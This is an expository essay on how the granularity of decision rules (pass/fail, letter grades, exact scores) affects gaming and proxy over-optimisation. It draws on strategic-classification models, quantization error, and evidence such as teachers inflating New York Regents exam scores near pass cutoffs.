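# Coarse and fine decision rules under gaming and proxy over-optimisation

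## What granularity means in a decision rule and how rules are gamed

A decision rule is a stated mapping from measured inputs to an outcome. For example, a bank turns a credit file into a yes or a no, and a school turns exam marks into a grade. A rule's granularity is how finely it distinguishes between cases. Granularity matters in a new way once the people subject to a rule know how it works and adjust what it measures. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists have all asked whether coarse rules are less vulnerable to this than fine ones, and how much less accurate they are.

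A school that marks an exam from 0 to 100 can report only a pass or a fail, with the pass mark at 50. It can instead report one of five letter grades, each 20 marks wide, so that a 61 and a 79 are both a B. Or it can report the exact mark. The economics paper *Pass/Fail, A-F, or 0-100?* puts university tenure decisions at the coarse end, ordinary school grades in the middle, and the SAT, the American college admission test, at the fine end. A student with 59 who earns one more mark gains nothing under pass/fail, a whole grade under letter grades, and one mark under exact scores.

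### Four kinds of granularity

People who call a rule "coarse" may mean any of four things, and the exam shows how easily they come apart.

The most familiar kind of granularity is the number of possible outcomes, which might be two, five, or a hundred and one. The number and fineness of the inputs can vary separately. A school might grade on one exam, or on an exam plus coursework, attendance and an interview, and it might record each of these to the nearest mark or only as satisfactory or not. Fine inputs can go with coarse outcomes. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) discusses certifiers who measure quality closely and then publish "Pass" when they could have published "73 out of 100". Coarse inputs can also go with fine outcomes, as when a checklist of twenty yes-or-no items yields twenty-one possible totals.

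Rules also differ in the size of the jumps between outcomes. Suppose a pass earns a £5,000 scholarship at one school and a £50 book token at another. Both schools have two outcomes and the same cutoff (the score at which the outcome jumps), but one jump is a hundred times the other. The legal scholar Adam Kolber makes most of this point in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016). He compares a smooth rule to a dimmer switch, where a small turn of the knob makes a small change in the light. He argues that courts have to draw lines, but that the consequences on either side of a line need not be far apart, so someone who has only just crossed into criminality could get a correspondingly light sentence.

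Finally, a rule can have exceptions, such as extra time for illness, a second attempt or an appeal. A pass/fail exam with forty pages of exceptions has coarse outcomes but is otherwise very fine. Designers often add such detail one patch at a time. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) describes a school that measures teachers by their hours in the classroom, which discourages them from planning lessons or consulting colleagues. The school can patch the rule by requiring those activities as well, but then good teachers lose the freedom to choose what would help their own classes most.

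The four can vary independently, but in practice they tend to change together. If the gap between the best and worst outcomes stays fixed, five evenly spaced grades have four jumps, each a quarter the size of the single jump under pass/fail, so more outcomes mean smaller jumps. But an employer who interviews only A students brings back one large jump, however many grades the transcript uses. An argument for small jumps can therefore be mistaken for an argument for many categories.

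Lawyers disagree about whether to make rules finer or coarser. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, favours smoothing where feasible, because a line drawn slightly in the wrong place then does only slight damage. Fennell (2021), in *Sizing Up Categories*, accepts that small errors near a sharp cutoff can have large consequences, but considers finer division only one of two remedies for misclassification and gaming. The other, which she thinks is underrated, is to lump cases together. Both papers argue from the structure of rules and do not measure how people behave, so they leave open which remedy suits a given rule.

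### Gaming and over-selection

The school in the example cares about what students know. It cannot see that directly, so it uses marks as a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the quality the rule's designer cares about. Gaming means changing the proxy to get a better outcome without changing the underlying quality. A student who learns the subject raises both their knowledge and their mark, while one who memorises the answers to last year's paper, hoping the teacher will reuse the questions, raises only the mark.

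Over-optimisation means selecting or training so hard on a proxy that performance on the true goal stops improving or falls. It is broader than gaming because it can also happen when no one games the rule.

Both are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in the better-known form that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The 1975 wording is more useful here because it doesn't require anybody to cheat.

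*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways a proxy can stop tracking its goal. In the simplest, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, and the chooser picks the cases with high proxy values. High values partly reflect good luck, so the chosen cases are on average worse than their scores suggest. Suppose students' true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and an exam adds normally distributed random error, also with a standard deviation of 10. Students who score 80 then have an average quality of 65. This gap results from selecting high scores on a noisy exam, even though no student has done anything to mislead the school.

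In that model, harder selection still helps, since students who score 90 average 70. The school is disappointed but no worse off. Real over-optimisation requires something more, such as a few enormous errors or a relationship that changes at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design range. A relationship between measured wind and damage that fits ordinary days well is then wrong in a storm.

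Manheim illustrates the difference between the cases with a classroom where students near the front tend to get better grades. If the teacher moves the weakest students to the front, the correlation probably disappears, and the teacher alone has caused this. If the teacher instead announces that part of the grade will depend on where students sit, students will game the rule by competing for front-row seats.

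Gaming and over-selection are worth distinguishing because they need different remedies. Keeping the criterion secret can prevent gaming, at least for a while, but it doesn't prevent over-selection. A basketball coach who recruits on height alone will miss many of the best players, whether or not the recruits know he is selecting for height.

Coarse rules might in principle reduce both gaming and proxy over-optimisation. Manheim suggests using a measure as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise. Salespeople who earn a bonus for hitting a target then have less reason to claim credit for colleagues' sales or to put customers off by pushing too hard. A pass mark works the same way, since marks above it earn nothing. But Manheim also reports a counter-example from Steven Shorrock. After regulators capped the duty hours of airline crews, airlines began to schedule crews as close to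 the cap as they could, so some crews may now work more than before. Manheim offers these examples as illustrations, without data. They point to opposite effects, because a limit removes the incentive to go beyond it but also gives everyone short of it a target.

### The basic game

A general account of gaming needs a model of who acts when, and what they give up by acting. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard one. Its motivating example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. Parents could then buy large numbers of books that nobody will read.

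The game has two players, a designer and an agent. The designer moves first and publishes a rule f, which accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) every possible input. The agent has a true input x, sees the rule, and may present a different input y at a cost c(x, y). The agent's payoff is

f(y) − c(x, y).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so an agent who would otherwise be rejected will game the rule only if they can reach an accepted input at a cost below 2. The designer's payoff is the rule's accuracy after agents respond, meaning the probability that its verdict on the altered input y matches the correct verdict on the original x.

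Much depends on the order of moves. The designer must be able to commit, that is, to keep to an announced rule even when the data later favour another. Hardt and colleagues also want the rule to work even when it is public. They point out that secrecy is fragile, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its results.

For one natural family of costs, a single cutoff is an optimal rule. In this family, each state has a price, as a shelf of books does, and moving to a higher-priced state costs the difference between the two prices. The designer sets the cutoff on this price scale, higher than it would be if nobody gamed.

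Suppose that students in the exam example deserve to pass if their honest score is above 50, that honest scores are evenly spread from 0 to 100, and that each faked mark reduces a student's payoff by 0.2. A pass is worth 2, so students will fake up to ten marks to get one. With the cutoff at 50, everyone with an honest score above 40 passes, including the one student in ten who doesn't deserve to. Raising the cutoff to 60 makes the rule perfectly accurate again, because only students with honest scores above 50 can reach it by faking ten marks or fewer. However, the deserving students between 50 and 60 each waste 1 on average, half the value of the pass, on faking marks, and the designer's payoff doesn't include that waste.

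Gaming alone, then, is a weak reason to choose a coarser rule. When everyone games to the same extent, the designer can correct for it by moving a cutoff or subtracting a constant from every score. Unequal gaming ability, where some agents can raise the proxy more easily than others of the same quality, is a harder problem. Suppose each faked mark costs half the students 0.2 and the other half 0.4. The first group will fake up to ten marks and the second up to five. A cutoff at 60 fails some deserving students in the second group, and a cutoff at 55 passes some undeserving students in the first. No cutoff brings the error below 2.5 per cent of all students, and moving it between 55 and 60 changes only how much of that error is deserving students failing and how much is undeserving students passing.

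More complicated costs make the problem harder still. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in general, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP. However, when they tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, a small amount of gaming was enough for it to beat a standard classifier, even when their assumptions about the spammers' costs were substantially wrong.

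The model judges accuracy against the original input, so it counts every change as gaming, even when parents buy the books and then read them to their children. It therefore cannot show how a rule's granularity affects honest effort. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, argue that students who care mainly about their rank in class often work hardest when the school reports A, B or C instead of exact scores. Their argument for coarse grades does not depend on any conclusion about gaming.

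### What coarse categories cost

If nobody games them, coarse grades simply throw information away. Fennell observes that someone reading a transcript has to treat every B in a course as the same. If a B covers 60 to 80, the reader's best guess for any B student is the midpoint, 70, which is nine marks too high for a student who scored 61 and nine too low for one who scored 79.

Engineers worked out the average size of this error long ago, under the name quantization, which means replacing a continuous quantity with a limited set of levels. Gray and Neuhoff (1998), in *Quantization*, trace the result back to a treatment of rounding by Sheppard in 1898. Let each category have width w and let scores be evenly spread within it. The error e from using the midpoint then lies anywhere between −w/2 and w/2 with equal likelihood, and its average square is

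(1/w) ∫ e² de = w²/12, with the integral running from −w/2 to w/2.

For the exam this gives the following.

| Rule | Category width w | Mean squared error | Typical error in marks (square root) | Share of the variance in scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 50 | 50 | 208 | 14.4 | 75% |
| Five grades | 20 | 33 | 5.8 | 96% |
| Ten grades | 10 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 99% |

Halving the width cuts the squared error to a quarter, so the first few categories remove most of the error. Going from pass/fail to five grades removes 175 points of squared error, and going from five to ten removes only 25 more. The formula's accuracy depends on how scores are distributed. *Some properties of uniform step size quantizers* (Bucklew and Gallagher, 1980) shows that with the best choice of equal steps, and as the number of levels grows, w²/12 is the right benchmark for scores confined to a finite range,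 as exam marks are, while for some unbounded distributions the error stays above it. The formula also measures distance from the score, which is itself only a proxy. If an honest mark already misses a student's true quality by about six marks, a squared error of 36, then using five letter grades roughly doubles the total squared error.

Errors from gaming can be measured on the same scale. Suppose the school reports exact scores, and half the students add 12 fake marks while the other half add none. The school knows this but cannot tell which students added marks, so it subtracts 6 from every score and is wrong by 6 each time, for a squared error of 36. Five letter grades would produce a squared error of 33 even without gaming. Switching to them would therefore reduce the error slightly if it stopped the gaming entirely, but increase it if even a tenth of the gaming error remained. If the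 gamers had added only 6 marks, the squared error from gaming would be 9, and switching to five grades would make the error much larger even if it stopped all gaming.

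## How cutoffs change the incentive to game

Merging scores into categories removes the incentive to game for most people and concentrates it on those just below a cutoff. Under five letter grades, a student with 65 marks gains nothing from two fake marks, while a student with 79 gains a whole grade from one. Coarse grades also discard information, so they are a worthwhile defence against gaming only if they reduce it enough to make up for that loss.

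### A worked example

Which effect is larger depends on how much effort gaming takes. As an invented example, suppose agents' honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. One rule gives each agent one unit of reward per point. Another sorts scores into categories of width w and gives w units for each step up, so the total at stake is the same. The calculations ignore the two ends of the scale.

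Suppose every agent can add up to 2 points to their score for free. Under the exact score, everyone adds 2 points and gains 2 unearned units of reward. With categories of width 10, only the fifth of agents within 2 points of the next cutoff can benefit, but each of them gains 10 units. With categories of width 20, a tenth of agents gain 20 units each. The average unearned reward is 2 units in all three cases, because with categories of width w, a share 2/w of agents gain w units each.

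The average unearned reward is the same under all three rules, but the mean squared unearned reward is 4 under the exact score, 20 for categories of width 10 and 40 for categories of width 20. Part of the unearned reward cancels an error that the categories had already made, because the agents who move up a category are those near its top, whom an honest grade under-rewards. If each category gives a reward equal to its midpoint, the total squared error against the honest score is w²/12 + 4 for categories of width w, which is about 12 for width 10 and 37 for width 20, compared with 4 for the exact score. A designer who knows that gaming adds 2 points can correct for this under any of these rules by subtracting 2 points from every score or raising every cutoff by 2, but as before this only works fully when everyone games to the same extent.

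Gaming usually takes effort, and a bigger lie tends to take more. Suppose that adding m points takes m²/4 units of effort, so that each further point takes more than the last. Under the exact score, an agent's net gain is m − m²/4, which is largest at m = 2, so everyone adds 2 points and uses 1 unit of effort.

With categories, an agent who is x points below the next cutoff gains w by crossing it and pays x²/4. Crossing is worthwhile when x is at most 2√w, so a share 2/√w of agents do it. The cost, averaged over all agents including the honest ones, is

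(1/w) ∫ (x²/4) dx = (2/3)√w, with the integral running from 0 to 2√w.

These formulas hold for categories at least 4 points wide. The table also includes two rules that each have one cutoff somewhere in the middle of the scale.

| Rule | Share of agents who game | Average unearned reward | Average cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Categories of width 10 | 63% | 6.3 | 2.1 |
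| Categories of width 20 | 45% | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| One cutoff worth 100 | 20% | 20 | 6.7 |
| One cutoff worth 10 | 6.3% | 0.63 | 0.21 |

Fewer agents game a coarser rule, but those who do inflate their scores more, because the prize is larger. As long as the total at stake stays at 100 units, waste rises with every step towards coarseness. Only the last rule wastes less than the exact score, because it puts just 10 units at stake. In this example, a single cutoff wastes less than the exact score if it is worth less than about 28 units. But a designer willing to lower the stakes to 10 units could instead spread them evenly over the scale, at a tenth of a unit per point. Everyone would then add a fifth of a point and waste 0.01 units.

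Coarse categories can reduce waste at unchanged stakes when gaming costs the same however much it achieves, as with paying a bribe or hiring a forger. If agents can add up to 2 points for a flat fee of 1 unit, everyone pays under the exact score, but only a fifth of agents pay under categories of width 10. The average waste falls from 1 to 0.2, although the total squared error still rises from 4 to about 12. A fee of 3 units reverses the result, because nobody pays it for a 2-unit gain under the exact score, while the same fifth of agents still pay it for a 10-unit gain under categories.

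The exact score does best when every fake point costs more than it earns. At a constant cost of 2 units per point, nobody games it. Categories are still gamed, because however much a fake point costs, some agents will be close enough to a cutoff to gain by faking. With categories of width 10, everyone within 5 points of the next cutoff gains by gaming. That is half of all agents, and the average waste is 2.5 units. Making the categories wider doesn't help, since at width 20 half the agents still game and the average waste doubles to 5 units.

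### The case for linear pay

A bonus for reaching a target gives uneven incentives to an agent who can watch the results come in. Someone well ahead of the target can relax, someone hopelessly behind may as well give up, and only someone who could still hit or miss it has a strong reason to work. *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) models an agent who works over a period and sees the results as they arrive. The agent influences a total that also fluctuates at random, and is equally averse to risk at every level of wealth. Under these assumptions, the best contract pays a fixed sum plus a constant share of the final total.

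Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, extends the argument from effort to deception in company budgets. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting a budget has a reason to understate what is achievable while the company is setting the target, and later to move revenue or costs between periods to hit it. Jensen recommends pay that rises linearly with performance and does not depend on the budget target.

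Paying a fixed rate per unit removes the incentive to shift sales between months. A salesperson who sells 95 units in January and 110 in February, with a £1,000 bonus for any month with sales of at least 100, can double the total bonus from £1,000 to £2,000 by recording five of February's sales in January. At a fixed £10 per unit, the salesperson earns £2,050 over the two months whichever month the five sales are recorded in.

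However, linear pay does not stop salespeople from inventing sales. An invented sale earns £10 in any month, and the salesperson will invent some if the first few are easy enough to fake, just as everyone in the worked example adds 2 points to an exact score. The case for linear pay is therefore strongest where gaming means moving results around or where every unit is hard to fake, and weaker where a little exaggeration is easy. Many designers also cannot use a linear rule because they must make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to admit an applicant or award a diploma.

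### What happens just below real cutoffs

If people game cutoffs as the example predicts, the gaming should be visible in the distribution of scores. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) uses a simple model of a teacher who values passing a student at β and loses κ for each mark of inflation. The teacher raises a failing score exactly to the pass mark if the shortfall is at most β/κ, and otherwise leaves it alone. With β = 10 and κ = 2, this is the constant-cost case above, so scores go missing in the five marks below the cutoff and pile up on it.

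The New York Regents exams, which high school pupils in the state take to earn a diploma, show this pattern clearly. For most of the 2000s, a pupil needed at least 55 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for a basic diploma and at least 65 for the more prestigious Regents diploma. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers. The main sample in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) covers 1.6 million core exams taken by about 515,000 New York City pupils between 2004 and 2010. It includes only each pupil's first attempt at a subject, because retakes by pupils who had failed could produce a pile-up on their own.

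Dee and colleagues estimated how many scores teachers had changed by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution, leaving out the scores around 55 and 65, and then comparing the curve with the actual counts near those cutoffs. The counts were lower than the curve predicted just below each cutoff, and higher by a similar amount at or just above it. They conclude that teachers raised about 44 per cent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, which was about 6 per cent of all the exams.

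State guidelines gave teachers an opportunity to raise scores by requiring a second marking of maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. In English, one extra point on an essay typically added four points to the final score, enough to turn a 63 into a 67. Teachers who were only correcting mistakes would have lowered some scores as well as raised others, and would have had no reason to stop at the pass mark. But in maths and science, almost all the surplus scores were exactly 55 or 65. The city's tests for younger children also had important cutoffs, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores are distributed smoothly across the cutoffs.

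The size of the jump also seems to matter. Some public colleges and high schools in New York use scores of 75 and 85 to award course credit or decide entry to particular courses, and Dee and colleagues find only a little manipulation at those scores. Manipulation at 55 also declined over the period, which they attribute to the state's gradual withdrawal of the basic diploma. This fits the worked example, in which a less valuable cutoff tempts fewer people.

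Dee and colleagues think that many teachers manipulated scores simply to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Pressure on schools to raise results does not explain the manipulation. Teachers lifted 60 per cent of scores just below the cutoffs in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city accountability schemes, and 42 per cent after both were in place. In a randomised experiment that tied staff bonuses partly to exam pass rates, schools with bonuses manipulated scores slightly less than the others, at 41 per cent against 44. So the person who games a rule may be a sympathetic official rather than the person being judged. Sievertsen (2022), in *Assessments in Education*, reports a similar finding by Diamond and Persson from Sweden, where teachers mostly raised the marks of students who had done worse than their earlier results predicted.

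Cutoffs also attract gaming outside schools. Colombia used a poverty score, based on household interviews, to decide who could receive social benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011) found in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* that a sharp jump in the number of households appeared at the eligibility threshold after the scoring formula became known. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were trading eligibility for votes.

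Car makers also respond to cutoffs in American fuel-economy policy. The tax on inefficient cars rises in steps, and the labels on new cars round fuel economy to a whole number. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that manufacturers adjust their vehicles so that ratings land just on the favourable side of a cutoff. Some of these adjustments may save a little fuel, so not all of them are gaming in the strict sense. The cutoffs still steer engineering effort towards models that are close to one.

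Schools can also respond to a cutoff without changing anyone's marks, by focusing their teaching on certain pupils. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago schools after reforms that judged them by how many pupils reached a set standard. Reading and maths scores rose for pupils in the middle of the distribution but not for the weakest, who had little chance of reaching the standard. Sievertsen reports that Reback found the same in Texas in 2008, where pupils near the cutoffs improved and others improved less than they otherwise would have. The gains near the cutoff may be real learning rather than gaming, but which pupils benefit still depends on the cutoff.

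This evidence shows that people respond strongly to cutoffs, but not that exact scores would have attracted less gaming overall, because the usual method only detects gaming that changes abruptly at a cutoff. If New York teachers had also added two points to every exam in the city, those points would have shifted the whole distribution without creating a gap at the cutoff. Dee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe what they measure as the additional manipulation around the cutoff.

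### Raising the cutoff

If people can reach a cutoff by gaming, the most direct response is to make it harder to reach. Raising the pass mark from 50 to 60 in the earlier exam example made the rule accurate again, but some deserving students then had to fake marks to pass. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give a similar example with scores from 1 to 100. Anyone with an honest score of at least 50 is qualified, acceptance adds 1 to a person's payoff, and each faked point subtracts 1/3. A cutoff at 52 makes no mistakes, but qualified people with honest scores of 50 and 51 lose 2/3 and 1/3 respectively by faking the points they need.

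Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019) show in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this trade-off is general. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost qualified people would have to bear to be accepted. Their result covers cases where looking more qualified always costs more and looking less qualified costs nothing. As the cutoff rises from the level that would be best without gaming, accuracy improves up to some point and then declines. The burden never falls, and every gain in accuracy adds to it. The most accurate cutoff therefore imposes the heaviest burden of all the cutoffs worth considering, and Milli and colleagues argue that a designer should normally choose a cutoff between that one and the one that would be best without gaming.

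The burden also falls unevenly. In the earlier example, faking a mark takes 0.2 units of effort for one group of students and 0.4 for the other. A deserving student with 55 marks therefore needs 0.6 or 1.2 units to pass a cutoff at 58, depending on their group, and 1 or 2 units to pass a cutoff at 60. Raising the cutoff increases the difference between the groups from 0.6 to 1. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a more accurate rule widens the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups.

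A higher pass mark on the Regents exams would have had the same problem. When schools are ranked by the share of near-miss scores that teachers raised, that share was 24 per cent at the 10th percentile and 56 per cent at the 90th. If the state had added a few points to the pass mark to allow for generous marking, it would have penalised pupils at strict schools for generous marking elsewhere.

Sometimes the designer also cannot raise the cutoff any further. Braverman and Garg describe a test of intelligence that counts the books in a person's study. As books get cheaper, the designer has to keep raising the required number, until that many books no longer fit in the room.

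### Random and noisy cutoffs

A designer who can only accept or reject can still use a lottery to make the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score. Braverman and Garg illustrate this with two equally large groups of applicants. Qualified applicants have a score of 2, the highest possible, and unqualified ones have a score of 1 but can fake a 2. Acceptance gives an applicant a payoff of 1, and faking reduces the payoff by 0.5. A rule that accepts only 2s will end up accepting everyone, so no fixed rule is right more than half the time. Suppose the designer instead accepts every 2 and a randomly chosen half of the 1s. Faking then raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only offsets the reduction in payoff, so they gain nothing by it. The rule is right about every qualified applicant and half of the unqualified ones, or 75 per cent of the total.

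In general, to remove the incentive to game, the chance of acceptance should rise between any two scores by no more than the cost of faking the difference. Braverman and Garg study applicants with a single score, assuming that lowering it costs nothing and that moving to a score directly never costs more than moving there in stages. They measure a rule by its accuracy minus the cost of gaming to qualified applicants. By this measure, some gradual rule that nobody games is always at least as good as any other rule.

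The gain can be small. In an example with scores from 1 to 100, a fixed cutoff at 52 makes no mistakes but puts a total burden of 1 unit per hundred applicants on qualified people. A gradual rule could accept one-third of applicants who score 49, two-thirds of those who score 50 and everyone who scores higher. Nobody would game this rule, and it would average two-thirds of a mistake per hundred applicants.

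Randomness can make a larger difference to a rule with many categories. In the worked example with categories of width 10, suppose the designer announces that, once the scores are in, it will shift all the cutoffs by the same random amount between 0 and 10 points. An added point then has a one in ten chance of carrying an agent over a cutoff worth 10 units, so it earns 1 unit on average, the same as under the exact score. Agents who care only about average rewards will therefore game the categories exactly as much as they would game the exact score, which is not at all if each fake point costs 2 units. Two agents with the same score still receive the same grade, which removes one common objection to lotteries.

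Randomised rules are hard to commit to. If a lottery works, nobody games it, so the designer sees ungamed scores and could do better by ignoring the lottery and accepting exactly those who qualify. Applicants who expect this will go back to gaming. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their setting, whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than the best fixed rule, the designer can gain by abandoning it after people have responded. Where many institutions select from the same pool, as colleges do, each has even less reason to keep its promise to randomise, because most of the benefit goes to the others.

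Noise in the measurement itself avoids this, because the designer never sees the precise score. Cramming for the SAT raises a student's expected score, but chance factors such as how well they slept can still put them on either side of a cutoff. Braverman and Garg show that a fixed cutoff on a noisy score can have the same effect as a lottery. In their two-group example, suppose half of the unqualified applicants who don't fake show a 2 by chance. Faking then raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance by only 0.5, and accepting every 2 gives the right decision 75 per cent of the time.

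The amount of noise a rule needs depends on the cost of gaming. If normally distributed noise has standard deviation σ, one extra point raises the chance of clearing a cutoff by at most about 0.4/σ. In the worked example with categories of width 10 and a cost of 2 units per fake point, a σ of 2 limits that increase to 0.2. An extra point is then worth at most 2 units, so nobody has a reason to fake one. The noise puts about 16 per cent of agents in the wrong category, whereas gaming would have put half of them in too high a category. Raising every cutoff by 5 points instead would put every agent in the right category, but agents would spend an average of 2.5 units each on fake points.

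Noise can also make a rule fairer. Braverman and Garg consider two groups with the same qualifications, one of which finds gaming somewhat harder, and a designer who must use one cutoff for both. Without noise, the most accurate cutoff suits the larger group better, so the smaller group gets less accurate decisions whether its members find gaming easier or harder. Enough noise to deter both groups from gaming makes decisions equally accurate for both. It can also raise overall accuracy, but only for some combinations of how hard gaming is for each group.

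All of this requires people to act before chance has determined the outcome. Pupils taking the Regents exams faced uncertainty because they couldn't know how their answers would convert into a final score. Their teachers had the conversion charts and the finished papers, so they faced none. Ishihara and Sawada make a related point about retakes. Students who retake an exam cannot control their new score, so scores don't pile up at the pass mark. But only students who failed have a reason to retake it, so there are still fewer scores below the pass mark than there would be without retakes.

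Research on repeated decisions is less favourable to hidden lotteries. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) consider a designer who judges a series of agents and picks a rule at random each time. They cite a 2023 result by Ahmadi and colleagues that if agents must respond without knowing which rule the designer drew, the designer's extra mistakes, compared with the best fixed rule, can grow in proportion to the number of agents. If the designer reveals the rule first, it can keep these mistakes growing more slowly than in proportion.

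The apparent conflict with Braverman and Garg arises because the two models make different assumptions about the effort or money that gaming takes. In Hutton and colleagues' model, each agent can imitate certain other profiles without any effort or money and cannot imitate the rest at all. Any improvement in the odds is then worth taking, so making the improvement smaller deters nobody. A lottery helps only when each further step of gaming takes some effort or money.

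### Hiding the rule

An agent who doesn't know where a cutoff is faces much the same problem as one who knows that it will move at random. Secrecy can therefore protect a rule with cutoffs in a way it can't protect an exact score, where every extra point helps wherever the agent starts. The Colombian poverty score fits this, since the jump at the threshold appeared only after the formula became known, which ended the protection.

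People who don't know the current rule can still learn from earlier ones. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model applicants who respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students do when universities publish last year's cutoffs. They find that hiding the rule can lead the designer to make more mistakes. In the worst case, it multiplies the number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long applicants remember old rules, so a γ of 0.9 means ten times as many. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different profiles that applicants can disguise as the same one.

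Much of the damage comes from mistaken gaming, where applicants change their profiles in ways that don't help them. When the rule is public, an applicant who cannot reach an accepted profile has no reason to change anything, so the designer sees that person's honest profile and can learn from it. When the rule is secret, applicants may make these unhelpful changes, and the designer no longer sees their honest profiles. The bounds assume the worst possible sequence of applicants and a designer who doesn't randomise, so they show that secrecy can backfire, but not that it usually does.

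Revealing part of the rule may work better than revealing all of it or none. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two-thirds of applicants are qualified and the rest can imitate them. Imitation lowers an applicant's utility by 0.75, and acceptance raises it by 1. If the designer publishes its rule, which accepts only the qualified profile, every unqualified applicant imitates that profile and the rule is right two-thirds of the time. Suppose the designer instead says, truthfully, that it is using either this rule or one that accepts only the unqualified profile. An unqualified applicant who thinks both equally likely expects the same chance of acceptance with either profile, so they have no reason to imitate and the rule is right every time.

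The example proves that partial disclosure can help, but it depends on applicants taking seriously a rule that would reject every qualified person. A few published results would correct that belief. Cohen and colleagues also mention a more realistic case, a technology firm that tells job candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions. Candidates who know the subject can prepare, and the others have nothing specific to memorise.

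### Central marking

Higher, random and hidden cutoffs all change what people gain from gaming. New York instead ended the manipulation of the Regents exams by changing who could do it, without moving the cutoffs. After newspapers reported on the suspicious scores in early 2011, the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just short. At the 65 cutoff, the share of near-miss scores that teachers raised fell within a year from 73 to 17 per cent in one group of schools and from 62 to 13 per cent in another.

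The first group then joined a trial of central marking, in which teachers from other schools marked the papers. In June 2012 manipulation in those schools was 0.4 per cent, too low to distinguish from zero, while in the second group it was still 12 per cent. A year later every high school in the city used central marking and the manipulation had disappeared. The trial is good evidence that central marking removed the manipulation that remained after the ban on re-scoring. Dee and colleagues caution that they never observed central marking without the ban, so they cannot say whether it would have been enough by itself.

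After the reforms, pupils whom teachers would once have helped had to pass on their own. Among pupils who scored around the cutoff, the share who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points. Many of those who failed studied again and retook the exam, and within two years the shortfall had shrunk to 11 points. The share who reached at least 70 within two years rose by nearly 10 points, so some pupils learned considerably more than they would have without the reforms.

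Dee and colleagues also compared these pupils with others who had scored safely above the cutoff, before and after the reforms, to estimate the effect of a lifted score. It made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to take the exams for an advanced diploma, probably because pupils who should have repeated the basic material moved on without it. The reforms ended the practice of lifting scores but did not reduce the reward for reaching 65.

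## How many grades a manipulable test should have

In the examples so far, each grade carried a fixed reward. But often the reward depends on what an employer, buyer or regulator takes the grade to mean, and that changes as more people game the test. Economists who have modelled this recommend anywhere from two grades to infinitely many, depending on what they assume.

### When gaming cheapens the grade

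A supplier who disguises bad goods as good ones gets more of them through a test, but also gives buyers a reason to distrust the result. The working paper *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2018) uses this distrust to discourage gaming. In its model, an agent has many items, some good and some bad, and wants a buyer to approve as many as possible. The agent can make a bad item test as if it were good, at no cost. The buyer knows how often the agent does this but cannot commit to punishing it, so she approves any item that is likely enough to be good.

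Suppose there are 30 good items and 70 bad ones. The buyer gains 1 from approving a good item and loses 1 from approving a bad one, so she approves a grade if at least half the items in it are good. If the test is a perfectly accurate pass/fail, the agent disguises 30 of the bad items as good. Sixty items then pass, half of them good, so the buyer is just willing to approve them all. Her gain is 30 − 30 = 0, the same as with no test. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that in this model she gets nothing from any test with two grades.

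A third grade changes this. Suppose that, without gaming, the test gives these results.

| Grade | Good items | Bad items |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 0 |
| Middle | 10 | 10 |
| Low | 0 | 60 |

The buyer approves the 40 items in the high and middle grades and gains 30 − 10 = 20. If the agent disguises any bad items, some land in the middle grade, which then contains more bad items than good. The buyer stops approving that grade, and the agent loses all the approvals there. The agent's best response is to disguise 30 bad items, so that 20 of them join the 20 good ones in the high grade. That brings the total back to 40 approvals, so the agent gains nothing by gaming.

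The middle grade works because it is only just good enough for the buyer to approve. A designer who is unsure how many items are good would need to leave some margin, or the buyer might reject the middle grade from the start.

Adding more passing grades improves the test further. The best test in this model has one failing grade and a continuum of passing grades, each with a slightly different share of good items. As the agent disguises more items, the buyer rejects more of the passing grades, starting from the lowest. The designer sets the grades so that the agent loses as many approvals as it gains at every level of gaming, up to the point where the buyer would reject everything. With 30 good items and 70 bad ones, this test lets through about 7 bad items instead of 10, which raises the buyer's gain from 20 to about 23, compared with 30 under perfect information.

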